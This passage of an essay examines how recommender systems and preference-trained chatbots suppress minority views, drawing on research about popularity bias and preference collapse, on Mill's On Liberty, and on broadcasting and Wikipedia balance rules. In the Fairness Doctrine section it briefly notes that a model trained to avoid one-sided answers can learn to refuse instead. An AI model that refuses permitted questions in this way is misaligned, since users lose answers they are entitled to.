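The uniform correction more than doubled the mismatch on two of these sets and reduced it only on the larger film set. On both film sets and a set of beer ratings, the uncorrected system's recommendations were on average slightly less popular than people's earlier choices, so pushing everyone towards obscure items could easily widen the gap. This seems to conflict with the 2019 study, but Schirmer and colleagues used a newer kind of algorithm and lists of 100 items instead of ten. Their results show that a developer shouldn't assume that every system has the bias, or that recommending less popular items is always fairer.

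The individual correction helped on every set, but only by 4% to 16%. It largely preserved accuracy on two of the four sets and slightly improved it on the beer ratings. Tests like these may overstate how much corrections in general reduce accuracy, because a recommendation counts as right only if the person had chosen that item, and people are more likely to have come across popular items.

### Recommenders built on language models

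A language model is trained on text about many obscure films and books, so its recommendations might depend less on what other users clicked. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, by asking for 50 recommendations per user based on lists of films, music or books the user liked. ChatGPT-4 matched or beat conventional systems and balanced novelty with variety. Both models did especially well for new users. But the researchers discarded suggestions that weren't in the catalogue, so the results don't cover everything a user would have seen.

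*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), however, still finds popularity bias in the models it tests. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that unmodified models often have a weaker bias than conventional systems but can also amplify it. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) describes existing attempts to correct the bias as mostly basic.

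Preference training can make the bias much worse. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, studied language models that learn to recommend through DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The preferred item in each comparison is one a user chose, and the rejected item is usually a random one the user hadn't chosen. So a little-known film can lose thousands of comparisons without anyone having watched and disliked it.

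In one experiment, a model recommended films or books without knowing anything about the user. Ordinary fine-tuning on people's choices tilted it slightly towards the most popular of five groups of items. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it recommended almost nothing outside that group. Gao and colleagues proved why this happens. If the old model recommends two films equally often and users chose one three times as often as the other, the optimal new model recommends them in the ratio 3^β to 1, where β is the strength of training. The ratio is 3 to 1 when β is 1, 9 to 1 when β is 2, and 59,049 to 1 when β is 10.

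A popular film is a sensible guess for a stranger, so this test alone doesn't prove that users were worse off. But Gao and colleagues also found a correction that improved both accuracy and fairness. They used the model's own recommendations as the rejected items, so anything it recommended too often lost more comparisons and was then recommended less often.

Another correction changes what each reward is compared with during training. A reward of 0.5 is good for users whose answers usually earn 0.3 but poor for users whose answers usually earn 0.8. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) compared each reward with past rewards for users with similar tastes, instead of with the other answers in the same batch. When the model had to pick a user's next film from four, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. The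 gain was small, and the method requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

### How preference training sharpens a majority

The same effect can occur in chatbots. In the first section's example, a 60/40 split among raters became about 98/2 in the trained model when β was 10. Here β works like the site's choice of front page. When β is 1, each answer appears in proportion to its support, but at higher values the most popular answer appears more often than its share of support.

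That example assumed that the old model gave both answers equally often, which it rarely does. The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer that 40% of raters prefer, depending on how often the old model gave it.

| How often the old model gave the minority's answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 14% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
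| 5% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Repeating the training creates a loop, because each round makes the minority's answer rarer among the candidates that raters see in the next. If the developer starts the second round from the new model and the rewards stay the same, two rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one at β = 10. With four candidates per question, the chance that at least one is the minority's answer falls from 94% before training to 39% after one round and 7% after two. Most raters who would have chosen that answer then can't, because it isn't among their candidates. Raters in the Community Alignment study were in a similar position when their candidates included no traditional answer.

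### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the trained model practically ignores a minority's preference. They trace it to the penalty for drifting from the old model. Because the penalty preserves the old model's tendencies, an answer the old model never gave keeps a probability of zero, however many raters would like it. This happens even if the reward model is perfect, and other penalties of the same type don't prevent it.

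The majority of raters doesn't always benefit. In the top row of the table, the old model usually gave the answer that most raters liked less, and at β = 1 the trained model still gives that answer 86% of the time.

Without the penalty, a model learns to give only the answer with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, calls this preference collapse. A 51/49 split among raters would be enough to eliminate the less popular answer. A developer who can adjust only the penalty's strength therefore has to choose between keeping the old model's imbalance and exaggerating the raters' majority.

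Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which is larger for answers the model seldom gives. The ideal model then gives each answer in proportion to exp(reward), so if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model's answers split 60/40 too, regardless of how the old model answered.

The plain version of this correction failed. The smaller of the two models tested produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the words are) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. This was probably because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber sensible answers, so even a tiny probability for each adds up to a lot of nonsense. The researchers then gave the variety bonus only to answers that the old model was reasonably likely to produce, and kept the old penalty for the rest. This brought the models' preferences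 closer to those of the reward model than standard training did, by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

The compromise does little for views the old model hardly ever expressed, because answers expressing them still fall under the old penalty and remain rare. The measurements also concern exact wordings rather than views. A long text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so two long answers can differ enormously in probability even when they say the same thing. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length helps explain why the old models seemed to favour one of two answers so heavily. The results are good evidence that training inherits an imbalance, but weaker evidence about how often a whole point of view disappears.

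### Near-duplicates of a mainstream answer

Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer can delete exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch, and their number can influence the reward model even though that number is meaningless.

Suppose 65 of 100 raters rank answer A over B over C, and the other 35 rank B over C over A. The usual method follows the Borda rule, which adds up each answer's share of the votes in its comparisons. B gets 0.35 + 1.00 = 1.35 and A gets 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30, so B, the favourite of the 35, has the highest reward. If the model also writes a paraphrase of A, and raters split evenly between the two versions, A's total becomes 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.80 and B's becomes 0.35 + 0.35 + 1.00 = 1.70, so A ranks above B even though no rater has changed their opinion.

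Whether adding a copy of an answer helps the majority depends on which other answers it beats. A second version of C would instead help B, which beats C every time.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that adding near-duplicate answers to the data can change which answers standard reward training favors, and they showed this in a small test. They had an AI model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions that featured romance earned the highest average reward at first, but descriptions that featured art earned the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data.

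The proposed remedy weights each answer by how much of the range of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases therefore share the weight that a single version would have had. If the two versions of A count for half each, B leads again by the same margin as before. In the Paris test, adding the duplicates hardly changed the weighted rewards.

The method depends on the developer's choice of a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. Two letters of condolence may differ only in one sentence that mentions prayer. A crude measure would treat them as copies, even though that sentence matters most to a religious reader. Procaccia and colleagues also say that they don't know how common harmful duplicates are in real training data, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably be more balanced than theirs.

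### One answer instead of a list

A recommender system usually offers a list and often adapts it to the user, so an unusual film can appear eighth without displacing the favourite. A chatbot usually gives only one answer, and then the second most popular answer is left out, even if it was nearly as popular as the first.

Chatbot users can ask the same question again, but this helps little after strong training. In the 60/40 example, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of seeing the minority's answer at least once if β is 1, a 46% chance if β is 5, and an 8% chance if β is 10. Asking for a gentler version works much better because it changes the question. But users can ask only for what they know is missing, just as a library's readers can request only books they have heard of.

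Erasure is also harder to detect in a chatbot. A film site's staff can count the films in its catalogue that it never recommends, but nobody has a list of all the answers a chatbot might have given. On the other hand, a musician whom a recommender leaves out loses income, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, while an answer usually has no owner who suffers directly.

### When one answer really is better

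Developers can reply that training is meant to concentrate on the best answer. If 84% of raters recognise the right answer to a sum, a chatbot that matched the raters exactly would give a wrong answer 16% of the time, which nobody wants. Popularity can also be evidence of quality in recommendations, since the best songs in the music experiment rarely failed in any world.

Training a model hard on raters' preferences works well for sums, but the rewards don't show why raters disagreed, so a developer can't tell from them alone where else it is safe. Training hard on everything gets the sums right, but it also removes replies that some raters preferred, such as a tactful answer to a friend with a bad business idea.

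Matching the raters' split is a poor remedy for questions of taste too. When a chatbot can't tell whether a user wants a plain reply or a tactful one, offering both would serve the 40% who prefer tact better than being tactful at random 40% of the time.

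## What is lost when an AI leaves out dissenting views?

When an AI leaves out dissenting views, its users lose a chance to discover that the common view is wrong or incomplete, or to understand it properly if it is right. Mill made this argument about public debate in *On Liberty*, where he held that people who accept the common view lose the most. Much of his reasoning applies to chatbots. The main difficulty is that Mill was criticizing people who silence others, while a chatbot that omits an opinion doesn't stop anyone from holding or publishing it.

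### Tyranny without laws

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill recalls that many earlier reformers expected elections to end tyranny, since a nation would have no reason to oppress itself. He replies that the people who hold power are not always the people they rule. He adds that "the will of the people" in practice means the will of the largest or most active part of them, or of those who get themselves accepted as the majority.

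The majority doesn't need laws to get its way, because it can punish dissent with disapproval. Mill thought this social tyranny could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because, although its penalties are usually milder, it reaches further into daily life and is harder to escape. He thought public opinion was as effective as law against people who depend on others' goodwill to earn a living, since being refused work can silence them as effectively as prison.

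Custom hides much of this pressure. People seldom think to justify the rules they grew up with, because everyone around them finds them obvious. Mill concluded that society should restrain an adult, whether by law or by the pressure of opinion, only to prevent harm to others.

### Mill's reasons for hearing dissent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that if everyone in the world but one agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. He thought the numbers didn't matter because suppressing any opinion means "robbing the human race", including people not yet born. He argued that this holds whether the opinion is true, partly true or false.

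If the opinion is true, suppressing it keeps everyone else in error. People who suppress it because they are sure it is false are treating their own certainty as proof. Mill considered the objection that governments constantly have to act on uncertain beliefs, as when they raise taxes or go to war. He answered that acting on a belief is different from preventing others from refuting it, and that we are entitled to rely on a belief only if critics have been free to attack it and have failed. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise and gentle man who persecuted Christians because he believed their religion would break society apart.

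Mill thought it was more common for each side to have part of the truth. In the eighteenth century, nearly all educated people admired modern civilisation, and Rousseau shocked them by praising simple living. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth overall than they were, but had noticed things they had missed. When two opinions each have some merit, Mill wanted people to encourage the minority one, since it probably represents interests that others are neglecting.

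Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never hear objections don't learn why their own view is right. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," Mill wrote. After a while they may also forget what the view means. Mill thought most Christians of his day respected the sayings of the New Testament without letting them affect their behaviour, whereas the early Christians, who had to defend their faith, took them seriously. He made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to be said for the wrong side.

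Mill thought the majority had much to lose when dissenters keep quiet. Dissenters still have their opinions and can discuss them in small circles, but conventional people may never hear those opinions, and many become afraid to follow a line of thought in case it leads to a forbidden conclusion.

### What the argument implies for a chatbot

Suppose a user asks whether a city should cap rents, and the chatbot replies only that caps discourage building, a common view among economists. If that view is wrong, nothing in the answer helps the user notice. If it is true but incomplete, the user may not learn that caps can protect existing tenants from sudden increases. If it is the whole truth, the user can repeat it but may be unable to answer someone who disagrees.

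The risk of error grows when many people rely on similar systems. A person with one mistaken teacher may later meet a better one. But suppose every chatbot states the same 1,000 accepted views and omits the objections to them. If 50 of the views are wrong and nobody knows which, asking a second chatbot won't help. The chatbots' agreement would give false reassurance, as with the AI judges in an earlier section.

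Mill's claim about understanding is harder to assess. He supported it with the history of religions, but people today may understand many things well without ever hearing them disputed. A chatbot can also explain the reasons for a view without presenting an opposing one. Mill would probably reply that people pay more attention to reasons when they need them to answer someone.

The argument is weaker for matters of taste. If 60% of people want plain advice and 40% want tact, neither group is suppressing a truth. Mill also defended variety in ways of living, but mainly because people differ in what helps them flourish.

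### How varied are chatbots' claims?

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with a web search to measure how much they leave out. The study tested 27 language models on 155 topics, ranging from free speech and nuclear weapons to events and public figures in 12 countries. Each topic was put to the models in 200 phrasings based on real users' requests, such as asking for an essay. The models answered each request twice, once from memory and once with extracts from web pages, which produced 1.7 million answers. Another AI model then broke these into about 70 million separate claims.

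The researchers then grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated a score that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat:

diversity = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and the sum covers every group. We can read the score as a number of equally common claims. If a model makes four different claims about a treaty equally often, the score is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, the score is 1.8, although all four still appear.

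For comparison, the researchers scored up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. These are the average scores:

| Source | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models given extracts from web pages | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google's top results | 3,110 |

The web results were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, or put the other way, GPT-5's answers were 15.7% less varied than the web results. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages were a less complete sample of what a search could find.

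Answers became more varied between 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, all except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current systems may have narrowed the gap further or closed it. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same material.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were better represented for five of the countries, and the local-language articles were not clearly better represented for any. Mill similarly wrote that people who trust the opinion of "the world" usually mean the part of it they know, and that the same habits that make someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist in Peking.

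### What the diversity score leaves out

The score doesn't measure whether the missing claims are true, relevant or worth knowing. If a page makes ten accurate claims equally often and someone adds five false rumours that are just as common, its score rises from 10 to 15, so some of the variety in the web results may be error or padding. A model could also score well by listing many minor facts while leaving out the one serious objection to the accepted view.

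The score also doesn't describe what one person sees, since few people ask about a topic in 200 ways or read 40 web pages about it. The study chose topics with fairly thorough Wikipedia articles, so it provides little evidence about obscure ones, where minority knowledge may be most at risk. It is good evidence that these models drew on a narrower range of claims than the web offers, but it doesn't show how many of the lost claims Mill would have regretted losing.

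UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* describes a study that asked earlier OpenAI and Anthropic chatbots about environmental problems. The chatbots tended to suggest cleaner technology and public education. They almost never mentioned "environmental justice", and they avoided proposals to rethink endless economic growth. Users need to hear such ideas before they can decide whether to reject them.

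### Advice that favours existing policies

Chatbots can also favour whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy, and put each one to at least six of 11 models, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026).

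The policy questions were the most carefully controlled. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause. When the prompt described the pause as an existing policy that the staffer might repeal, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

The researchers built 24 scenarios of this kind from four subjects, three types of user and two wordings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 answers. Another AI model sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

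The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new. The study also reports that the odds were 7.5 times higher for existing plans, but odds make the difference look larger than the percentages do. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

The chatbots gave existing policies a large advantage even though the stated costs and benefits were the same, which is close to what Mill meant by accepting custom without asking for reasons. Part of that advantage may be justified, since some caution about change is sensible. Repealing a policy takes effort, people may have made plans around it, and its survival is some evidence that it works.

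The results were less clear outside policy. The chatbots showed no strong sign of the bias on recipes or home heating. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that they recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but less often in both countries than people there were buying them. A chatbot that copied what people do would have matched the sales figures. The bias can therefore work against a majority as well as a minority, if most people want something new.

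Research on moral dilemmas has found similar results. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models preferred doing nothing even more strongly than people did. The models' answers also depended on whether the question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant acting, which didn't affect people in the same way.

### Is it enough to provide dissent on request?

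Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This is good advice, and it works even if the user doesn't know what the alternative might be. But the user has to suspect that something is missing, and people who find the accepted view obvious are the least likely to ask.

Mill also thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest. A teacher who summarises an opponent's case before refuting it tends to leave out what makes it persuasive. A chatbot that argues for a view because a user asked it to may do the same, even if it writes well.

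The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance and gave the dissenter the same ones in both cases.

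Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while a sincere dissenter did more to make them reconsider the question.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether people dismissed the devil's advocate because they didn't know what the person really thought. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who kept their real opinion private, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. Even an advocate who believed the assigned argument was less effective, which suggests that assigning the role weakens the argument's effect.

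Nemeth said in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent might change their mind or yours, while a devil's advocate will keep playing the part whatever you reply.

A chatbot that argues a case on request looks much more like the devil's advocate, because the user knows it would have argued the opposite just as readily. But the dissenters in Nemeth's experiments were people, and users may react differently to a machine they never expected to be sincere.

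Assigning someone to dissent can still be better than having no dissent. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. Mill also accepted simulated dissent as second best to the real thing. He praised the Catholic Church for hearing a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint, and he thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should invent some and give them the strongest possible arguments.

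A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by directing users to real dissenters. It could quote a tenants' organiser on rent caps and link to the organiser's article, instead of inventing an organiser and writing a speech for them. This would also bring in outside material, which raised the variety of claims in the Copenhagen study.

### AI dissenters in groups

Researchers have also tried adding an AI dissenter to group discussions, where junior members may be reluctant to contradict senior ones. This is an attempt, on a very small scale, to counter what *On Liberty* calls social tyranny.

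In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate while groups made decisions. One junior member said it had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought it gave minority opinions a little more power and drew attention to options the group had overlooked. This fits Asch's finding, described earlier, that people conform much less when one other person disagrees with an otherwise unanimous majority. Nemeth says such an ally helps even when wrong.

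Participants also complained that the AI sometimes spoke at the wrong moment. The researchers suspect that moderate criticism improves decisions, while constant criticism tires people and makes them stop using the tool. Neither the participants' impressions nor this hypothesis establishes that the groups made better decisions.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system in which group members can privately send objections to an AI, which rewords them and presents them to the group as its own opinions. If nobody sends an objection, the AI writes one. The AI is designed to speak once after about eight messages from group members, so that they all have time to contribute.

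The system protects dissenters from disapproval, but Nemeth's experiments make its drawback clear. The rest of the group can't tell that the objection is sincere, and may dismiss it as something a machine was designed to produce. The dissenter also can't openly defend it. Anonymity may still help a junior employee who fears for their job more than it weakens the argument, while someone in a safer position would probably do better to speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this choice by examining both AI counterarguments and AI mediation in groups whose members have unequal power.

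### Truth doesn't always win

Critics of Mill often object that truth has no special power to win an open debate. The better-funded side can speak more often, and a simple falsehood may be easier to believe than a complicated truth. People often call Mill's view the "marketplace of ideas" (a phrase he didn't use) and point out that bad products can sell in markets.

But Mill called the idea that truth always survives persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and listed religious movements that rulers had crushed before Luther's succeeded. He thought truth's only advantage was that people tend to keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. He admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme and mainly helps calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. Many chatbot users are probably in that position.

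His argument therefore needs only the weaker claim that hearing objections corrects more errors than it causes. Whether this is true depends on the audience. Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 accepted views are false, and that 100 users ask about each view. If an objection persuades 30 in 100 users to give up a false view, it corrects 50 × 30 = 1,500 errors. If it also persuades 2 in 100 to give up a true one, it creates 950 × 2 = 1,900 new errors, more than it corrects. If it misleads only 1 in 100, it creates 950, and including objections does more good than harm.

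These invented numbers make the critics' case look reasonable, because most objections to well-supported views are wrong. Mill could reply that the calculation leaves out people who keep a true belief and come to understand it better. It also counts each error only once, though someone who discovers that an accepted view is false may correct it for everybody. But a new falsehood can also spread, so this reply doesn't settle the matter.

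### Repeating a falsehood can spread it

Psychologists have found that repetition alone makes a statement more believable. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false. A chatbot that mentions a false rumour for the sake of balance could therefore make it more believable.

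Mill's defence of free speech doesn't require every speaker to repeat every opinion. His exception for mathematics suggests that a chatbot needn't invent doubts about a proof, and he would presumably have extended it to other questions where all the evidence supports one answer. Giving a weak view equal space creates false balance (see the next section). Where there is a serious dispute, the chatbot can present an objection with the best answer to it, which serves Mill's purpose better than the objection alone.

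Mill also accepted limits on speech that leads directly to harm. He thought people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A chatbot's developer could draw a similar line between explaining an extremist's argument to a student and writing a leaflet for a march that night.

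### Leaving a view out is not the same as silencing it

The most serious objection to using Mill here is that he was writing about coercion. A chatbot that leaves out a minority's view of rent caps doesn't fine anyone, and nobody loses a job or a friend as a result. Every answer has to omit something, and an encyclopaedia doesn't persecute an author by leaving out an eccentric theory. The omitted view is also still available in books and on other websites.

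This objection is right about whether dissenters are wronged. Mill's principle applies to people who use force or social punishment against an opinion, and it would be a stretch to accuse a chatbot of either. Showing that an omission wrongs the minority takes another argument, such as the claim that people deserve a share of influence over a system that serves them. Mill made a similar claim about seats in parliament.

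The loss to listeners doesn't depend on why they never heard the opinion. Mill thought that beliefs lose their meaning even in free societies, because controversy dies down and nobody challenges them. He regretted this even when the consensus was correct, and wanted teachers to find a substitute for a real opponent. A user who never hears the case for rent caps is equally ignorant of it whether a censor removed it or a chatbot left it out as too unusual.

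How much the user loses depends on their other sources of information. Someone who also reads newspapers and argues with neighbours will probably hear about rent caps anyway. A person who gets most of their information from chatbots may not, and switching to another company's chatbot will help only if it gives different answers. Mill opposed a state monopoly on education for a similar reason. He thought it would make people too much alike, and that state schools should exist, if at all, only as one of many competing experiments.

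## How much space should an answer give to a minority view?

A minority view should usually get space in proportion to its support among people who know the subject, and the answer should say how much support it has. Mill's reasons for hearing dissent don't determine how much space it should get. Too much space makes a weak view look as strong as the majority view, but readers can overlook a view that turns out to be right if it gets too little. Broadcasters and encyclopaedia editors have worked under rules about this for decades, and the rules differ mainly in whose support counts.

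### The Fairness Doctrine

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. It required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance, with coverage that had to "fairly reflect differing viewpoints", as quoted in Documentary's *What Is British Impartiality (And Can It Survive)?* (2025). Stations didn't have to give each side equal time. They could air a reply in a separate programme and choose who spoke, but they had to broadcast it free if nobody would pay for it.

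In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and then refused Cook free time to respond. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The Court reasoned that the government could make a licence holder share its frequency because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. It put the public's right to hear a range of views above the station owner's right to choose them. The justices said they might reconsider if the fairness doctrine turned out to reduce coverage of public issues.

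By 1985 the FCC believed that the fairness doctrine was discouraging stations from covering controversial issues. A station that ran a programme on nuclear power risked complaints, legal costs and demands for free reply time, while avoiding the subject carried almost no risk because the FCC hardly ever enforced the duty to cover controversy. Cable television had also weakened the argument that the scarcity of broadcast frequencies justified the doctrine. Congress voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

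Much of the evidence that stations kept quiet came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. But the incentive to keep quiet was real, and a chatbot's developer can easily recreate it. If training penalises one-sided answers but not refusals, the model will learn to refuse.

### Due impartiality in Britain

British broadcasters still have a legal duty of "due impartiality". Ofcom, the UK regulator, defines impartiality as not favouring one side, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Under its code, broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. On major political controversies, "an appropriately wide range of significant views must be included and given due weight", either in each programme or in clearly linked ones. Presenters outside the news may give their own opinions if alternative views are adequately represented.

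The BBC adds its own stricter guidelines. The 2025 edition, as quoted in Documentary, defines impartiality partly as "reflecting all relevant strands of public debate", but doesn't require "detachment from fundamental democratic values". This edition moved impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The government has since proposed giving the two equal importance in the BBC's next charter, IBC reports.

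The order could matter when a false claim is popular, because it may well be a strand of public debate. Chris Banatvala, a former director of standards at Ofcom, told Documentary that the regulator handles such claims with a principle of "settled matters". Human-caused climate change counts as settled, so a programme about it does not need to include an opposing view.

Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled. While investigating far-right networks for the BBC, the film-maker Havana Marking learned that the film would have to include an interview with the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Marking's team replied that nobody can be impartial about racism, and took the film to Channel 4, which works under Ofcom's code but not the BBC's guidelines. Banatvala also pointed out that Ofcom doesn't judge impartiality by airtime, since five minutes of hard questioning can be more impartial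 than ten minutes of friendly chat. That seems right, but it makes the rule hard to check from outside, and even harder to turn into a score for training an AI.

### Wikipedia's three sizes of view

English Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires editors to represent "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources" (quoted in Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025, *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*). Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which the policy calls *due weight*. The policy explicitly excludes weighting a view by how many editors or members of the public hold it.

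The treatment of a view depends on its size, following a test that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed in 2003:

| Standing of the view | How an editor can tell | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Standard reference works support it | The fullest account |
| Significant minority | It is easy to name prominent supporters | A shorter account, with its lesser support made clear |
| Tiny minority | Neither of these is possible | Nothing, except perhaps in an article about the view itself |

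So the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, while the article on the flat Earth discusses it at length. The policy applies the last row to a view "regardless of whether it is true". An editor who can prove a theory that nobody else believes must first publish the proof elsewhere.

Due weight allows editors to use biased sources. Johnson and colleagues explain that a government's website may be one-sided and still be a reliable source for that government's position. Due weight also doesn't require editors to take a middle position, since they are supposed to describe a dispute without resolving it.

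The obvious objection is that whoever decides which sources are reliable also decides which views are significant. Wikipedia's editors judge reliability through discussion. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, conceded that editors had rejected more right-wing than left-wing outlets, but attributed this to the American media rather than to the editors. Whether or not that explanation is right, views found mainly in the rejected outlets get less weight.

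A less obvious problem is that the policy disadvantages people who publish little. Johnson and colleagues note that some language editions have few sources in their own language. If the fishermen on a stretch of coast all think a fish stock is collapsing, but the only published survey contradicts them, their view has almost no standing under the policy until somebody writes it down.

### When a minority gets too much

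*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Of 340 articles, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that the change was natural. Another 35% mentioned both but stressed the human role, 6% presented only the human role, and 6% stressed doubts about it. American television was no better, with "balanced" treatment in 70% of news segments from 1995 to 2004.

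This is false balance, the equal treatment of views with very unequal support. Journalists could produce it without doubting the science, because quoting one person from each side was ordinary professional practice. ScienceBlog describes how politicians using sceptics' arguments overtook scientists as the most-cited sources in 1989 and 1990.

The Boykoffs also found that 78% of articles were balanced about what to do, presenting options that ranged from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. This figure is much weaker evidence of a failure. The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to tax them is partly a matter of values, so evenly split coverage of that question may have been fair.

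The BBC later had the same problem. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. Carbon Brief reports that Jones called the climate change coverage a "microcosm of false balance" that gave the impression of "two equally valid points of view". Jones recommended due weight instead. Ponsford (2014) reports in *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management* that, three years after the review, Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes. By contrast, a follow-up study by Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 American newspapers' coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

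An answer that reports a 95% consensus and then gives each side a paragraph may still mislead readers. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which the economists nearly all agreed from issues on which they were divided.

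### When a minority gets too little

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so it focused on advising people to keep their distance and wash their hands. That July, 239 scientists supported an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who argued that people could also catch the virus from much smaller particles that linger in indoor air, and that buildings needed better ventilation. The WHO changed its position in stages, and during 2021 it began to state in its public guidance that the virus could spread through the air beyond close range, especially in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms.

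In April 2020, a chatbot that gave views space according to their standing in official health guidance would have told users that COVID-19 was not airborne, or left out the possibility. It would have given people who sat two metres apart with the windows shut no reason to open them.

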